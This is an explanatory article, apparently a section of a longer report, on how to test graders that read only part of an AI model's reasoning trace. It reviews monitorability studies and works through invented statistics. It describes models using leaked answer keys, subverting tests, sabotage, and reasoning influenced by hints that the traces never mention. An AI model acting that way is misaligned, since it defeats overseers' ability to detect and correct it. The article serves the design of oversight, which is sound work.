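A developer who relies on skipped text for audits therefore has to keep checking that it remains informative. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates the monitorability of traces in general, during training and again before deployment. But an overall score can miss the loss of a rare remark, as in Redwood's scenario.

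The audit can itself put pressure on what the model writes. Suppose an auditor finds the remark at step 170 and the developer responds by lowering the reward for every trace that mentions a key. The second half of the trace then affects the reward, as the first half does, even though the original grader never reads it. Removing the answer key from the task's files would stop the cheating without penalising the remark. OpenAI's guidelines recommend a similar approach, in which agents and people clean up the training data so that models earn fewer rewards by cheating.

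## How can a partial reader be tested before anyone relies on it?

A developer can measure what partial reading loses by having one grader judge the same traces in full and in part, then checking both sets of verdicts against labels from an independent source. The test has five steps:

1. Fix one question, such as whether the model used a leaked answer key.
2. Collect traces with labels that don't come from the grader.
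3. Have the same grader judge each trace in full and in part.
4. Compare the two verdicts trace by trace.
5. Report recall, false alarms and localisation by position of the decisive step, by how often the trace restates the fault, and by whether the final answer is right.

### Where the labels come from

Labels are hard to get because nobody can look inside a model to see whether, for example, a hint influenced its answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues use three workarounds in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI. They run a prompt with and without a hint and compare how often the model gives the hinted answer. They choose problems with a few known solution routes, so a right answer almost certainly means the model took one of them. They also set impossible programming tasks, where passing the tests proves that the model subverted them.

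Each workaround has a weakness. Comparing prompts shows how often a hint works overall, but not whether it caused a particular answer. Problems whose solution routes are known provide no reliable negative cases, because a model with a wrong answer may have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues therefore wrote negative cases by hand to check that their monitor didn't output yes every time. In some sabotage tests, the monitor flagged models that had attempted sabotage and failed. These flags were labeled as false alarms, so the researchers had to filter the cases.

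For errors in reasoning, *ARBOR* (2026) lists human annotation and repeated continuations among the usual sources of step labels. Continuations are a poor choice if the model often corrects itself. For narrow problems, a program like the one Puduppully and colleagues used can label the answer and the derivation separately.

The tester also needs to know where the decisive step is. One way is to plant it, for example by inserting the same remark about an answer key at step 20, 100 or 170 in copies of one trace. Only the position varies, so problem difficulty can't explain a difference in recall. Planted text may stand out more than a model's own remark would, so the test should include real cases too.

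### Comparing the verdicts in pairs

Suppose a grader judges 300 faulty traces, once in full and once only up to the first candidate answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Decisive step | Traces | Caught by full reading | Caught by partial reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first answer | 240 | 228 (95%) | 234 (98%) |
| After the first answer | 60 | 42 (70%) | 0 |
| All | 300 | 270 (90%) | 234 (78%) |

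Partial reading lowers recall by 12 percentage points. If the partial reading caught every early fault that the full reading caught, then 42 faults were caught only in the full reading and six only in the partial one. The full reading may have missed those six because later text distracted the grader. Pairing the two readings of each trace narrows the 95% confidence interval for the loss to about 8 to 16 points, compared with 6 to 18 if the grader had read two separate sets of 300 traces.

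This reader has a recall of 78% but misses every late fault. If half of the faults in real use came after the first answer, its recall would fall to about 49%. The developer should also split the results by answer correctness, because Yeadon and colleagues' graders did much worse on faulty solutions that reached the correct answer. Restatements matter most when the grader samples passages.

The tester also needs sound traces to measure false alarms. For localisation, a flag should count only if the grader names the labelled step. Otherwise a grader gets credit for flagging a faulty trace even when it objected to a sound step. Excerpts should keep the original step numbers. If the grader is a language model, it should also read some traces in full twice, because its verdicts may vary from run to run and that variation could be mistaken for an effect of the missing text.

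### Why accuracy misleads

If one trace in 1,000 has a fault, a grader that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Guan and colleagues instead use a score they call g-mean², the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A grader that always flags or never flags scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. If the full reading in the invented test had a false-alarm rate of 10% and the partial reading 5%, the full reading would score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and the partial reading 0.78 × 0.95 = 0.74.

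G-mean² doesn't depend on how common the fault is, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For a grader with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, g-mean² is 0.98 whether half the traces are faulty or only one in 1,000 is, while F1 drops from 0.99 to about 0.17. But g-mean² is less helpful for planning the work, because it doesn't reflect how many alarms will be false. With one faulty trace in 1,000, this grader would raise about ten false alarms for every fault it caught.

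A developer should report the detection rate and the true negative rate as well as their product, g-mean². In one setting in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), explicitly telling the model to act on a nudge raised the monitor's detection rate by 11 points. But g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496, because the monitor also raised more false alarms.

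Tests with hints need a different measure of recall. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of those 85 points, so a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers is given a recall of 100%. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint is responsible for 94% of those answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore treats this measure as an upper limit on true recall. Guan and colleagues recommend tasks where the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, such as open-ended questions, which reduces the ambiguity.

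### How many known cases are enough?

If a partial reader misses a share p of faults, its chance of missing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that a perfect result still allows at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

| Largest miss rate allowed | Known cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To stay at 1% with one miss, the developer would need about 470 cases.

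Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For a partial reader, there would be six groups if the decisive step can fall in three positions and the answer can be right or wrong. Limiting the miss rate to 1% in each group would take about 1,800 cases in total, while 300 cases spread evenly would limit it only to about 6%. Six hundred copies of one trace with a remark planted in different places wouldn't count as 600 independent cases.

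### Random full reads

Planted cases test only for faults that somebody thought to plant. The developer can also have a random sample of real traces read in full to find out what a partial reader misses in practice.

In a batch of a million traces where one in 1,000 shows the behaviour, reading a random 1% in full means 10,000 full reads. These should turn up about ten of the 1,000 cases if the full reader recognises them all. If the partial reader had flagged six of those ten, the four it missed would suggest about 400 misses in the whole batch, since each sampled trace represents 100. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 1,000.

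Even if the partial reader had flagged all ten, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Finding 300 natural cases would take about 300,000 full reads, or nearly a third of the batch. Random full reads are therefore good for discovering unexpected faults and large gaps in recall, while planted cases can set a tight limit on the miss rate for a known fault. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 10,000 reads would also produce about 100 false alarms, which someone would have to separate from the ten real cases.

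The developer can have graders read more of the traces where faults seem more likely. For example, a grader might read 10% of traces in which the answer changes and 0.5% of the others. Each fault found in the first group then counts as 10 in the estimate, and each fault found in the second counts as 200. Every trace needs some chance of being selected, because the sample can't support an estimate for traces that had none.

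Some traces should get a full read regardless of the random draw. These include traces that the partial reader flags, traces whose first and final answers differ, and excerpts that rely on a premise the grader can't see. If a random read uncovers a fault that the partial reader missed, the developer should have similar traces read in full until it is clear how common the problem is. More generally, a full read is worthwhile when

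chance of an unseen fault × cost of missing it > cost of the full read

If a full read costs $1 and a missed fault costs $5,000, the grader should read in full any trace with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a fault.

The test result can become outdated, because later training can change what a model writes. In one experiment, Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three topics in its trace, including reward hacking. Only one of their 13 evaluations showed a drop in monitorability. A developer who used a different question to repeat the test after training could easily have missed the drop.

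### Why agreement with a full reader isn't enough

A partial reader should be tested against labels, even though it would take less work to check only whether partial and full readings agree. When faults are rare, two graders who pass everything still agree perfectly. In the invented test, both readings missed the same 24 faults, which a measure of agreement would count as successes.

Graders can also fail when they read the whole trace. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to test methods of analysing traces. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a 2026 conference paper on these tasks, reports that human reviewers and language models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance.

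In one task, the grader reads a trace by Qwen3-32B up to a certain point and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To get reliable labels, Ivanova and colleagues continued each trace 50 times from that point. They labelled a trace "yes" if the model stopped after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 continuations, and "no" if at least 45 ran for more than 200 tokens. They discarded all other traces. They also balanced the two classes by length, since a grader could otherwise do well by guessing that long traces were about to end.

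When Ivanova and colleagues tuned the GPT-5.2 monitors on unfamiliar material, the monitors said "yes" in 93% to 100% of cases, although "yes" was correct in only half of them. In one trace from a related problem, Qwen checked its answer 13 times without changing it, which illustrates how hard it is to tell which check will be the last. The model's activations did contain information about when it would stop, since in more than 90% of comparisons, classifiers trained on them ranked a trace that was about to stop above one that was not.

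These results don't show how often full reading fails in general, because the researchers looked for tasks on which it struggles. Several tasks also require predicting what the model will do next rather than judging what is in the text, and language models still did best on some of the nine tasks. But the results do show that a full reading must be tested before it can serve as the answer key.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems on a more ordinary grading task. A jury of three OpenAI models judged whether DeepSeek-14B's analyses of security flaws in code were correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the full trace, the final answer and a reference answer, yet it matched the human label in only 42% of 59 cases. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have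 matched 53%. In one case, the jury accepted a claim that null characters could cause a memory overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

The comparison with 53% makes the jury look worse than it was, because a rule that calls everything correct catches no faults and has a g-mean² of 0. The counts in the paper's appendix show that the jury withheld the label "correct" from 25 of the 28 flawed analyses, but also from 17 of the 31 sound ones, for a g-mean² of about 0.40. The researchers also deliberately included a large share of cases that monitors get wrong. Still, two human experts with the same material agreed moderately with each other, while the jury agreed with each of them only slightly more than by chance.

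No grader can find a fault that the model never wrote down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) studied details in prompts that systematically influenced at least 19% of the relevant traces. The models needed their written reasoning to reach the answer, but the traces almost never mentioned the influence. A partial reader could agree with a full reader on all of these traces while both missed the influence.

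### Could the grader have used only the answer?

A grader can also get every verdict right without using the trace. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B questions with a note saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. They then gave GPT-5.4 the question, trace, final answer and answer key for each case, and asked whether the note had changed DeepSeek's answer. GPT-5.4 classified all 22 cases correctly. So did a simple rule based only on the final answer, because the changed cases all ended in the professor's option and the others all ended in the right one.

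Even the perfect score is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 84.6% to 100%. Recall was measured on only the 11 changed cases, so the monitor could miss up to about 24% of such cases in wider use. The researchers also selected the cases by how the model responded to changes in its activations, so the cases may not be typical.

An answer-only rule won't always do this well. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether a model's own values bias its answers. Monitors did much worse for every model when they saw only the response to the user, where the models rarely disclosed the bias.

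A test of partial reading should therefore include an answer-only grader as a baseline. It should also pair faulty and sound traces that end in the same answer, so that the answer gives nothing away. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses a similar baseline, defining the "uplift" from a trace as the monitor's accuracy with the trace minus its accuracy with the prompt alone. A developer could extend this to partial reading:

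share of uplift kept = (partial − baseline) / (full − baseline)

Suppose a grader's accuracy on balanced cases is 60% from the answer alone, 78% from an excerpt and 90% from the full trace. The full trace adds 30 points and the excerpt adds 18, so the excerpt keeps 60% of the benefit of reading.

### Checking whether the shortened trace still makes sense

A developer can also check the shortened text itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether a human can follow the text, and coverage measures whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer. A trace that says only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" for the long side of a right triangle gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it omits the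 derivation.

To test the coverage and legibility scores, Emmons and colleagues removed random paragraphs or the most important step from traces that had led to correct answers on hard problems. Coverage fell, but legibility often stayed high, so a shortened trace can read well even without its most important step. Complete traces from five models averaged at least 95% of the maximum on both scores, so a clear drop in coverage after shortening probably comes from the missing text.

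A high score is less informative than a drop. Coverage concerns only the reasoning behind the answer, so in the invented 200-step trace, deleting the remark about the answer key at step 170 would probably leave both scores unchanged. Neither score measures whether the reasoning is sound. In one of the researchers' examples, a trace contains a correct solution to the triangle, followed by a made-up "Newton's law of triangles" that gives a different result. The trace still gets full marks because the final answer is right and the necessary derivation is present.

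Emmons and colleagues designed the scores for correct answers to difficult problems, not for models that try to evade a monitor. They also advise against using the scores as a training target.
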